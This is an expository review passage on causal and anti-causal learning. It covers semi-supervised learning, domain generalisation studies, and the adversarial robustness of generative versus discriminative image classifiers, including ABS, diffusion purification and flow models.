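The earlier example of a cause plus uniform noise showed the same dependence on p(Y) for continuous variables. A backward rule can be as simple as the forward rule and still become wrong when p(Y) changes. Suppose X = Y + noise, where Y and the noise are both uniform between 0 and 1. The backward rule then loses its two bends, and the average cause for a given X is X/2. If the causes later range uniformly from 0 to 2, the old rule gives 0.8 for X = 1.6, but the correct average is 1.1.

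### What unlabelled data can teach

The same dependence can let anti-causal learning benefit from unlabelled data. Semi-supervised learning should not help if X causes Y, but if Y causes X, p(X) is a mixture of the distributions of X for each label, so unlabelled data may reveal those distributions. For example, if a disease raises a blood marker from about 10 to about 20, thousands of unlabelled readings form two clusters, and a few labelled ones are enough to identify which cluster has the disease.

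Schölkopf and colleagues tested this prediction by reanalysing three published comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary learning. They sorted the data sets by whether the features were mainly causes of the label or included effects of it. For classification, they put features that share a hidden cause with the label in the same group as effects.

| Comparison | Features cause the label | Features include effects or share a hidden cause |
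|---|---|---|
| 11 semi-supervised methods, 8 data sets | No significant gain on the only such data set | Gains on most |
| Self-training with 6 classifiers, 26 data sets | No significant gain on 3 data sets | Gains on several |
| Semi-supervised regression, 31 data sets | Little gain on 9 data sets (p = 0.65) | Lower error on all 7 (p = 0.016) |

The regression results are the strongest, since 0.016 is the lowest two-sided p-value that this test can give for seven data sets. The evidence for no gain in the causal direction is much weaker, because it comes from few data sets and a p-value of 0.65 does not show that the effect is zero. The researchers also describe their sorting of the classification data sets as subjective.

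In many real problems, the features include both causes and effects of the label, such as the risk factors and symptoms of a disease. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) show in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that the useful information in unlabelled data then lies in p(effects|causes). If a symptom is a noisy copy of the disease label, learning to predict the symptom from risk factors is almost the same as learning to predict the disease. Unlabelled causes can therefore help when they are paired with effects.

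Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculate how fast excess risk falls with the number of labelled training examples, m, and the number of unlabelled examples from the test distribution, n. Excess risk is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. The loss is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the table, k is the number of possible inputs and c the number of labels, and the rates leave out constant factors.

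| Causal direction | What changes | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Input causes label | Nothing, or only the input distribution | k/m |
| Input causes label | The mechanism | Does not fall to zero |
| Label causes input | Nothing | (c + 1)/(m + n) |
| Label causes input | Only the label frequencies | 1/n + c/(m + n) |
| Label causes input | Only the mechanism | c/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Label causes input | Both | (c + 1)/n |

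Under label shift, a model has to learn the new label frequencies from the n unlabelled examples, but it can learn the unchanged mechanism from all m + n examples. In the causal direction, unlabelled inputs contain no sign that the mechanism has changed, so no amount of them helps. The last row is the most surprising, because the model still learns even though the old labelled data are useless there.

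That result requires the unlabelled inputs to determine every part of the model. The medical test does not meet this requirement, since many combinations of prevalence and accuracy give 14% positives. Mixtures of Gaussians meet it, but only up to swapping the labels' names, because the two clusters of blood readings do not show which group is sick. Wu and colleagues also simplify by describing the inputs for each label with a single number. An image model needs far more numbers, so the rates do not imply that anti-causal image recognition is easy.

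### Methods that look for features unaffected by the shift

Another approach uses labelled training data from several environments, such as hospitals, to learn a representation that should remain valid in a new environment. In *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2025) assume that the label and the environment both influence the input. They look for a representation that is independent of the environment once the label is known. In practice, training penalises differences between environments in the average representation of examples with the same label. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, their method reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative they tested.

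Independence given the label does not make predictions stable when the label frequencies change. The medical test satisfies this condition, because its result depends only on whether the person is sick, but the probability of disease after a positive result still falls from 90% to 32%. A representation that satisfies the condition protects against changes in how a hospital's scanner renders the same disease, but a predictor that uses it may still need the correction by Bayes' rule. The method also assumes that what was stable across the training environments will remain so in the new one.

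Other causal structures call for different conditions. In a 2026 paper, Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three:

- The label causes the features: the representation should be independent of the environment given the label.
- The features cause the label, and a hidden variable influences the features: the label should be independent of the environment given the representation.
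- A hidden variable influences both the label and some of the features: the representation should be independent of the environment altogether.

These conditions can conflict. In the example, the medical test meets the first condition across the two populations. It violates the second because a positive result means something different in each population, and the third because positive results are rarer in one of them. Enforcing the wrong condition can remove the information that predicts the label. Behnam and Wang's method therefore measures how much a representation violates each condition while it learns to predict, and gradually gives more weight to the condition it can satisfy without losing accuracy. The method recovered the true structure in simulations and reached state-of-the-art accuracy on three image benchmarks. Its guarantees hold only if the environments differ enough to tell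 the structures apart.

Data from the training environments can never fully settle which relationships will hold elsewhere. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, therefore make a weaker assumption. They consider a hidden variable U that influences both input and label, and write

p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(u|x) · p(y|x, u)

In their example, x is a moral question, y is an answer and u describes the values of the person answering. Different panels attract different people, so p(u|x) changes, but people with the same values answer a given question in the same way. Only p(y|x, u) has to stay the same. The training data do not determine how p(y|x) splits into these two parts, so the method searches for a predictor that does well under the worst plausible split.

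They tested it on a version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training and the relationship reverses at test time. The method reached 76% accuracy, while six established methods scored around 10%. It still depends on an assumption about how a pretrained network encodes the hidden variable. On ordinary image benchmarks, its results were competitive but it did not have a comparable lead.

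### Do causal features generalise better?

If p(label|causes) is stable, a model that uses only the causes of the label might be expected to generalise better. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and expert advice to select one set of features that were almost certainly causes and a wider set that were arguably causes. For diabetes, the first set included education and former smoking, and the second added features such as obesity and diet, which diabetes can also influence. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

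Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and new domains on all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models did little more than predict the most common label in seven tasks. In all five tasks with identified effects, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, although the effects alone did no better than a constant prediction even in the training domain.

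Nastl and Hardt also tried five methods designed to find causal or invariant relationships on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Moving individual features in or out of the causal sets did not change the conclusion. The main exception was a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where removing the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is clearly a cause, so this result does not favour causal models either.

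These results are consistent with the theory, which gives a worst-case guarantee. If the features include every cause of the label and the mechanism is unchanged, the causal model has the lowest possible worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Real domains may differ only mildly, and real data sets often lack some causes.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the selected causes had no stable relationship with the label. In the income task, for example, the way birthplace and race related to income differed considerably between domains, while the relationships between many non-causal features and income hardly changed. They suspect wrong causal judgements or hidden confounders. In their simulation, the causal model won when the influence of the other features was reversed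 in the test data and lost when it stayed the same. The simulation's design guarantees this result, but the reply explains the benchmark results well. It also weakens the advice to use causal features in practice, since careful researchers with access to the literature could not reliably pick stable ones.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with X in every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls. Adding a feature that carries information about the confounder improves predictions, even if that feature does not cause the outcome. A model with all the features is more likely to include such a feature.

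Observing a cause can also make the interpretation of an effect more stable. Suppose that 50% of people exposed to a chemical are sick, compared with 5% of everyone else, and all of them take the medical test from above. A positive result means a 90% chance of disease for an exposed person and 32% for an unexposed one, whatever share of the population is exposed. A model that sees only the test result has to average over the two groups, so the correct probability of disease after a positive result is 77% if half the population is exposed and 49% if a tenth is. In this example, the model should therefore use both exposure and the test result.

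Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others if the domains are reweighted versions of each other. This holds when the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail when they depend on the label. In the medical test example, the best guess after a positive result is "sick" in the first population and "healthy" in the second.

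In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyse when causal knowledge helps if a few labelled examples from the new domain are available. They study linear regression with a large training set and several candidate feature sets that might have a stable relationship with the outcome. In their skin cancer example, one candidate set contains only causes, and another adds a symptom that may or may not look different in the new population. If the symptom looks the same, adding it improves the model and keeps it stable.

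The method trains one model for each candidate set on the old data, then uses the new examples to choose among the models or combine them. Even with unlimited old data, no method can reliably exploit the best candidate unless that candidate beats the others on the new domain by a margin of at least roughly log(number of candidates) divided by the number of new examples. In favourable cases, the number of new examples needed for an excess error of ε falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features. With 50 features and ε = 0.01, that is 50 examples instead of 5,000, ignoring constants. Large changes in the data-generating process tend to create large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts. This fits the results of Nastl and Hardt if the shifts in their data were mild.

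### Choosing features and choosing a direction of modelling

All of Nastl and Hardt's models predict the label directly from the features, so their experiments compare choices of features. Kilbertus and colleagues instead proposed keeping the effect as the input and modelling how causes produce it. When every pixel of an image is an effect of the object, restricting the model to causal features would exclude the whole image. Nastl and Hardt's tabular results therefore neither support nor refute Kilbertus and colleagues' 2018 argument.

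The medical test example shows how choosing features differs from correcting for a shift. The table gives the average log-loss (lower is better) in the population where 5% are sick, for predictions with and without the test result.

| Information used | Assuming that 50% are sick | Using the correct 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No test result | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Test result | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Dropping the effect makes predictions worse in both columns. Updating the label frequencies improves them in both rows, and a discriminative classifier can do this as well as a generative one.

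A model can also treat causes and effects differently. The semi-generative model of von Kügelgen and colleagues takes risk factors as given and models how they lead to disease and how disease leads to symptoms:

p(disease|risk factors, symptoms) ∝ p(disease|risk factors) · p(symptoms|disease)

Neither factor on the right changes when the risk factors become more or less common. A discriminative model of the left-hand side would be equally stable if it were accurate, but it could learn only from labelled patients. The semi-generative model can also learn from unlabelled patients, by fitting how symptoms vary with risk factors. In simulations with few labelled examples, adding unlabelled data in this way significantly reduced classification errors compared with training on the labelled data alone, with or without importance weights.

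## Attack experiments on classifiers that model how labels produce images

Kilbertus and colleagues' claim that a search through a causal model "cannot be fooled" assumes a perfect model. Experiments can test the weaker claim that a classifier with a learned model of how labels produce images is harder to fool than one that maps images directly to labels. Most of these experiments use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

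### Measuring robustness

The L2 size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L0 size is the number of pixels changed. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can make any change up to a given size.

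Nobody can test every possible change to an image, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack may lower the measurement. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This gradient masking has made many defences look much stronger than they were.

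The usual baseline is adversarial training, which trains an ordinary discriminative classifier on adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), this method reached a robust accuracy of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a classifier very similar to the one that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), trains a separate VAE on the images of each digit. It then classifies a new image as follows:

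1. For each digit, try 8,000 random latent codes in that digit's decoder and keep the best one. A good code gives a reconstruction close to the image and is not too unusual under the prior.
2. Improve this code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compare the scores of the ten digits and choose the highest.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, adding a small constant to each so that an image that no decoder can reproduce gets roughly equal probabilities for all digits.

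The encoders help train the decoders but are not used for classification, because Schott and colleagues consider encoders as vulnerable to attack as any other network.

The method guarantees that sufficiently small changes to an image won't alter its classification, because changing an image by a distance of ε changes its distance to any reconstruction by at most ε. Suppose the best reconstruction of the right digit is at distance 2 from the image and the best reconstruction of any other digit is at distance 5. If we ignore the prior, any change smaller than 1.5 leaves the right digit closest. On the MNIST test set, the guaranteed L2 distance averaged 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method based on adversarial training. The guarantee assumes that the search always finds the closest reconstruction, which Schott and colleagues consider nearly true in practice.

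The table shows accuracy against the most effective of the attacks tried on each image. The binary versions first turn every pixel black or white.

| Classifier | No attack | L2 up to 1.5 | L∞ up to 0.3 | L0 up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary standard network | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
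| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is by far the best under L2 attacks, and both ABS and binary ABS do well when the attacker can change only a few pixels. Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Its lead in the L∞ column also depends on the limit of 0.3, which the network was trained for. The median change needed to fool that network was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for binary ABS.

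Plain ABS gets only 8% accuracy under L∞ attacks. Making every pixel black or white raises this to 77%, but it also raises the standard network from 0% to 64%. Most of the protection against L∞ attacks therefore comes from this step, which works because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white already. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, also beats adversarial training under L2 attacks, so some of the benefit of ABS may come from comparing images by distance rather than from modelling how people write digits.

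Two other results fit the causal argument better. The altered digits that fooled ABS often looked ambiguous to people, as if halfway between two digits, while those that fooled the standard network looked almost unchanged. Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and searched for images that each classifier would label with at least 90% confidence. The standard and adversarially trained networks gave confident labels to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

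Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search inside ABS prevents an attacker from calculating exact gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage. They therefore included attacks that don't need gradients and one designed for ABS. The more serious limitation is that a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack.

### Deep Bayes classifiers

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) compares several assumptions about how labels, images and a latent code z are related. Its deep Bayes classifiers use one model for all labels. For each label, an encoder generates ten codes, which the classifier uses to estimate the joint probability of the image and label. This requires much less computation than the search in ABS, but it still uses the encoder at test time.

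The table shows the accuracy of the four generative designs under two L∞ attacks. One uses exact gradients, and the other estimates them from the classifier's output scores alone. The photographs show only aeroplanes and frogs because two of the designs had less than 50% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10.

| Assumed process | Digits, exact gradients | Digits, scores only | Photographs, exact gradients | Photographs, scores only |
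|---|---|---|---|---|
| z produces the label; both produce the image | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| The label produces z; both produce the image | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| The label produces z; z produces the image | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |
| z produces both the label and the image | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |

The attack limit is 0.3 for digits and 0.05 for photographs. Exact gradients make the attack much stronger, which suggests that gradient masking does not explain the classifiers' robustness. Li and colleagues found that classifiers that model how labels produce images were generally more robust than discriminative classifiers built from similar parts. Two of the discriminative designs failed on digits even under the weakest attack, at a limit of 0.2.

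The best result for digits under exact gradients is 29.7%, far below the 88% that adversarial training achieved at the same limit in Schott and colleagues' tests. In the most robust design, a hidden variable z produces both the image and the label, rather than the label producing the image. The reply to Arjovsky has the same structure, with the real object as the common cause. This design also forces all information about the image through z, and a smaller z improved robustness to L∞ attacks in further tests. A discriminative design with the same kind of bottleneck was also fairly robust to the weakest attack. Some of the protection may therefore come from limiting information, regardless of the direction of prediction.

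Generative classifiers can also reject images that have a low probability under their model instead of labelling them. On digits, this test detected attacks with changes of 0.3 or more. On photographs, it missed attacks with changes of 0.1, even though the changes were visible. An attack aimed at both the classifier and this test evaded detection more often but caused fewer misclassifications.

To handle all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from a standard discriminative network. The combined classifiers were about 90% accurate on ordinary images and clearly more robust than the standard network alone. This is a practical improvement, but the classifiers now model how labels produce another network's internal features rather than how objects produce photographs.

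### Defences that clean the image first

Other early defences used a generative model to replace the input with a similar image that the model could produce, then gave the result to an ordinary classifier. Kilbertus and colleagues cited several of these, including DefenseGAN and PixelDefend, as evidence for their proposal. By the time Schott and colleagues published, attacks had shown that these defences were ineffective. Schott and colleagues give two reasons: many adversarial examples already look like normal images, so the generative model has little to correct, and the classifier that receives the cleaned image is as vulnerable as before.

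Newer versions use diffusion models, which generate images by starting with noise and removing it in small steps. Diffusion purification adds some noise to the input, removes it with the model and classifies the result. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report that estimates of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% in the original evaluation to 46.84% and 45.83% in two re-evaluations with better attacks. The estimate fell to 16.8% when other researchers controlled the randomness in the procedure.

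A real attacker may not know which random numbers the defender will draw, so 16.8% could understate the protection in practice. But unpredictable noise does not make the model better at recognising what produced the image. Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification does not restore the original image. With one common method, purification raised the average L2 distance to the original from 1.08 to 3.64. The protection that remains with fixed randomness comes from compression. The model maps a neighbourhood of similar images to one about a quarter as wide, which reduces how much an attacker's change can affect the classifier.

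### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even an almost perfect model of p(x|y) does not guarantee robustness. Their counterexample uses a high-dimensional space. The table gives a version with 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes, A and B. Each class is spread evenly within each region.

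| Region | Distance from the centre | True share of A | True share of B | Model's share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0 to 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | About 10⁻³⁹% |
| Shell | 1 to 1.1 | 99.99% | 0 | Almost 100% |
| Outer ring | 2 to 3 | 0 | 99.9999% | 0 |

The model describes B exactly. Its only mistake is to spread A evenly over the core and shell together, which puts almost none of A's probability in the core, because in 1,000 dimensions a ball of radius 1 has only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.1. A is actually 100 times as common as B in the core, but the model assigns B a probability of almost 1 at every point there.

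This mistake is hardly noticeable on ordinary data. The model misclassifies about one point in 20,000, and the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model is only about 0.004 nats. But every point in the shell is within 0.1 of the core, so an attacker can move almost any point of class A, which makes up half the data, into the core, where the correct label is still A but the model outputs B. Checking for improbable inputs does not help, because the model assigns a higher probability density to the core than to the shell.

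With a finer balance of the shares and enough dimensions, the same construction works for any required accuracy of the model and any limit on the attacker's changes. It would fail in two dimensions, where the core would have 83% of the area and the model's mistake would be obvious. The example shows that a close fit to the data does not rule out such mistakes, which weakens the inference from "the model has learned the causal mechanism well" to "the classifier is robust". It does not show that real generative classifiers make these mistakes, or that discriminative ones avoid them.

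### Why the label contributes so little

Training a generative model usually means maximising the probability of the training data, or equivalently minimising

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

If a model ignores the image and gives ten equally common labels the same probability, the second term, which is the loss from predicting the label, is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had a loss of about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image, or roughly 10,800 bits in total. Predicting the label perfectly would therefore reduce the total loss by only about 0.03%. Modelling grass or fur slightly better could reduce it by more.

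On CIFAR-10, a model trained only to maximise the probability of images given their labels had 56.8% accuracy. Adding a loss for classification errors raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the model's fit to the images slightly worse.

The small contribution of the label also makes errors difficult to detect. If an image is about 20 bits more probable under one label than under each of the nine others, the classifier gives that label a probability of 99.999%. But the totals for two ordinary images can easily differ by much more than 20 bits, so an image paired with the wrong label doesn't have an unusual total.

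### The same attacks on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked two generative classifiers that also rejected improbable images. Both were flow models, which can calculate the exact probability of an image because all their steps are invertible. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients, and the boundary attack does not. They ran each attack in a basic version and in a version adapted to avoid rejection as well. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier without being rejected, with ranges giving the results for the two classifiers.

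| Data | Attack | Basic version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

The adapted boundary attack failed completely on MNIST and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, even though it was allowed a much larger L2 change on MNIST (1.5) than on CIFAR-10 (0.13). Both classifiers would have seemed fairly robust if tested only with the gradient-based attack.

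The basic version of the attack found undetected adversarial examples for more than a third of the MNIST images, so the adapted version's 0% does not mean that none existed. The adapted version starts from a real image of another class and has to stay among images that the detector accepts. Fetaya and colleagues therefore tested blends of two images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends became improbable in the middle, and only 0.5% of the paths between two digits avoided rejection throughout. On CIFAR-10, every path avoided rejection, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than real photographs.

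To find out why blends of two images were more probable under the model for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but blends were now as probable as in CIFAR-10. The difficulty therefore comes from variation unrelated to the label. This is a poor sign for the causal approach outside toy data, because photographs are full of such variation. They still regard ABS as proof that a generative classifier can be very robust, at least on MNIST.

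### Attacks on autoencoders and flow models

Generative models can be attacked even when they do not classify anything. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a scenario in which one person compresses a picture with a VAE's encoder and sends the code to another, who reconstructs the picture with the decoder. An attacker supplies a picture that looks like a kitten, but the recipient's reconstruction shows a request for money.

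Kos and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of attack on VAEs and a related model, using images of digits, house numbers and faces. The first trains a classifier on the latent codes and attacks that classifier, the second targets the reconstruction directly, and the third tries to match the latent code of a chosen target image. The first produced the worst reconstructions, partly because the added classifier made mistakes.

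Researchers disagreed about how vulnerable autoencoders are. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Tabacof and colleagues found autoencoders much harder to attack than classifiers, with VAEs slightly more robust than ordinary autoencoders. When Tabacof and colleagues attacked the output directly, they only managed to blur it, but Kos and colleagues found a similar attack very successful. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites the attacks as a reason not to assume that generative models make good defences.

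In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues replied that such attacks exploit the encoder. This is correct, since the attacker alters the image and the decoder accurately generates what the resulting code describes. It also fits the decision to leave the encoder out of ABS. But because the attacks exploit the encoder, they provide no evidence that decoders are robust.

Giving each factor its own coordinate cannot by itself protect a VAE against these attacks. If we rotate a disentangled code so that every coordinate mixes several factors, and have the decoder undo the rotation first, the VAE gets a much worse disentanglement score but reconstructs every image exactly as before, including adversarial ones. If a more disentangled VAE is harder to attack, the reason must be something else about its training. For example, a high β limits how much information the code carries, which could make the encoder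 less sensitive to small changes in the image.

Flow models are a more difficult case for the 2018 reply because they have no separately trained encoder. The network that generates an image from a code can also be run backwards to recover the code exactly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) attacked the probabilities that these models assign to images. The table shows the average loss on CIFAR-10 in bits per colour value, where a higher loss means the model assigns the image a lower probability. Hybrid training uses equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images.

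| Largest change, in steps of 1/255 | Ordinary training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

A barely visible change to a normal photograph could make the model assign it an extremely low probability. Pope and colleagues also altered an image of random noise until the model assigned it almost as high a probability as a real photograph, with a loss of 4.2.

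They explain the effect with a simple Gaussian model, in which the most damaging direction to move an image is the one where the data vary least. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, moving an average image by 0.01 in that direction takes it ten standard deviations from the mean and lowers its log-probability by 50 nats. An exact inverse of the generator does not prevent this, because the inverse can be unstable, as in the earlier example where it multiplied every error by 100. Training on adversarial images greatly reduced the problem, as it does for discriminative classifiers.

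### Classifiers built from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate far better photographs than the VAEs in these early experiments, and they can also serve as generative classifiers by testing how well they remove noise from an image under each label. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists adversarial robustness among the desirable properties of such classifiers, but notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, all rely on adversarial training. The paper's own method builds on adversarial training by adding training images from a diffusion model and training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. Both additions improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet.

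*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested whether those internal features are robust by themselves by training small classifiers and object detectors on top of frozen diffusion models, without full adversarial training. The resulting models were meaningfully robust and took little compute to train, but they were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks, both with and without attacks.

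These results show that learning to generate images produces useful features, but not that classifying by Bayes' rule makes a classifier robust, because in both papers the final classifier predicts labels directly from images. As with purification, an attack that handles randomness badly will also make a diffusion classifier that scores labels with random noise look more robust than it is.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

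Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, give a causal explanation that does not depend on the direction of prediction. They divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. Content and style are independent in general but become related once the image is known. For example, a dark picture of a cat could show a black cat in good light or a white cat in poor light, so knowing the lighting changes which cat is more likely. A network can learn to predict labels from such relationships. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers exploit this by changing the relationship between style and label without changing the content.

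Their method extends adversarial training by also predicting the label from an estimate of the style, on both ordinary and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under one standard attack from 51.9% to 54.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.6% to 80.4%. With a larger network and a stronger set of attacks, it raised the robust accuracy of two versions of adversarial training from 49.6% to 51.6% and from 52.5% to 54.1%. These gains are small, and they come from a discriminative classifier trained on adversarial examples. The method defines style as the part of the network's features that the label predictor does not use, so the experiments do not establish that attackers exploit style in the ordinary sense.

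Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial vulnerability without using a causal graph. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can destroy or reverse. Zhang and colleagues cite this explanation in support of their own. In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered images so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict labels in real data.

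If this is right, adversarial examples can arise even when a classifier correctly inverts the causal mechanism. Training favours any predictive pattern, including fragile ones. A generative classifier is not automatically protected, because a perfect model of p(x|y) includes the fragile patterns, and Bayes' rule then gives the same p(y|x) as a perfect discriminative classifier. The two kinds of classifier can differ only where at least one of them is imperfect, or on images that never occur naturally.

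Another explanation is geometric: in a space with many dimensions, a tiny region can be close to almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues studied a task with two nested spheres and found that an attacker could fool a classifier without moving a point off its sphere. Fetaya and colleagues note that a generative classifier might still detect such an attack if the correct class became improbable and no other class became more probable, but their own counterexample shows that this detection can fail. They conclude that the failure depends on the geometry of the data, not on how the model learns, and leave open whether the problem comes from the models or the data itself.

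Geometry explains why an attacker can reach errors even when they are rare, but not why the classifier makes them. The classifier's use of fragile patterns could be the reason, so the two explanations are compatible. Neither depends on whether the label causes the image. Both can explain why adversarial training helps, since it penalises errors near the training images and makes fragile patterns less useful.

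### Attacking a model that predicts effects

The attacker changes the effect in all these experiments, so they do not test Schölkopf's hypothesis about models that predict effects from causes. Attacking a network that simulates physical events would test it directly.

The attacker would have to change the cause slightly and make the prediction wrong, not merely different. If a network predicts where billiard balls will stop, a tiny change in the first shot can completely change the correct answer, and the prediction should then change with it. An adversarial example would be a slightly changed shot after which the real balls stop in almost the same places as before, but the network predicts that they stop somewhere else.

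The number of inputs would also matter. A billiard shot can be described with a few numbers, while a simulation of flowing water may start from the velocity at thousands of points. Under the geometric explanation, the water network should have more adversarial examples, even though both networks predict effects from causes. A fair test would therefore train one network to predict the later state of the water from the earlier one and another to do the reverse, with the same number of inputs and outputs. If only the second were easy to fool, that would support the hypothesis, but the experimenters would still have to rule out instability in the reverse task as the cause.

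## Generative classifiers on real-world distribution shifts

A classifier that is easy to attack may still cope with a new hospital or an unusual background, since nobody chose those changes to fool it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) found that generative classifiers outperformed discriminative ones under shift on all five standard benchmarks it used. Studies from 2026 found the opposite in some tests of the same kinds.

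### Scoring labels with diffusion and language models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. Many also take a label or caption as input, and they usually predict the noise more accurately when the label is right. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use this to classify an image x:

1. Draw random noise ε and a noise level t, and compute the noisy image xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε. The number ᾱₜ is near 1 for light noise and near 0 for heavy noise.
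2. For each label y, run the model on xₜ and y, and record the squared difference between its prediction and ε.
3. Repeat with other noises and levels, and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

Up to a constant, the average error approximates the negative of a lower bound on log p(x|y), so this is roughly Bayes' rule with equally common labels. The exact bound weights the noise levels differently, and those weights gave 71.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the plain average.

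We have to test all labels with the same noise, because the error depends far more on the noise than on the label. Suppose the right label has errors of 0.50 and 0.30 on two noise draws, and a wrong label has errors of 0.51 and 0.31. The right label has the lower error on each draw, but it would have the higher error if we tested it on the first draw and the wrong label on the second.

For text, Li, Kumar and Pathak put a token for the label in front of the text and train a language model to predict each token from the ones before it. The score of a label is

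log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

The classifier runs the model once for each label and picks the highest score.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The Waterbirds benchmark, which consists of images of waterbirds and landbirds, contains an obvious shortcut. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can classify 95% of them correctly from the background alone.

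Li, Kumar and Pathak explain why discriminative training favours such rules. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the network's output score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. With two labels it starts at 0.5, but it falls to 0.01 once the network can give the correct label a probability of 0.99 from the background alone. The typical images then hardly affect training, and the network can memorise the few exceptions. A generative classifier has to predict the bird's pixels as well as the water's, so it can't learn only the background.

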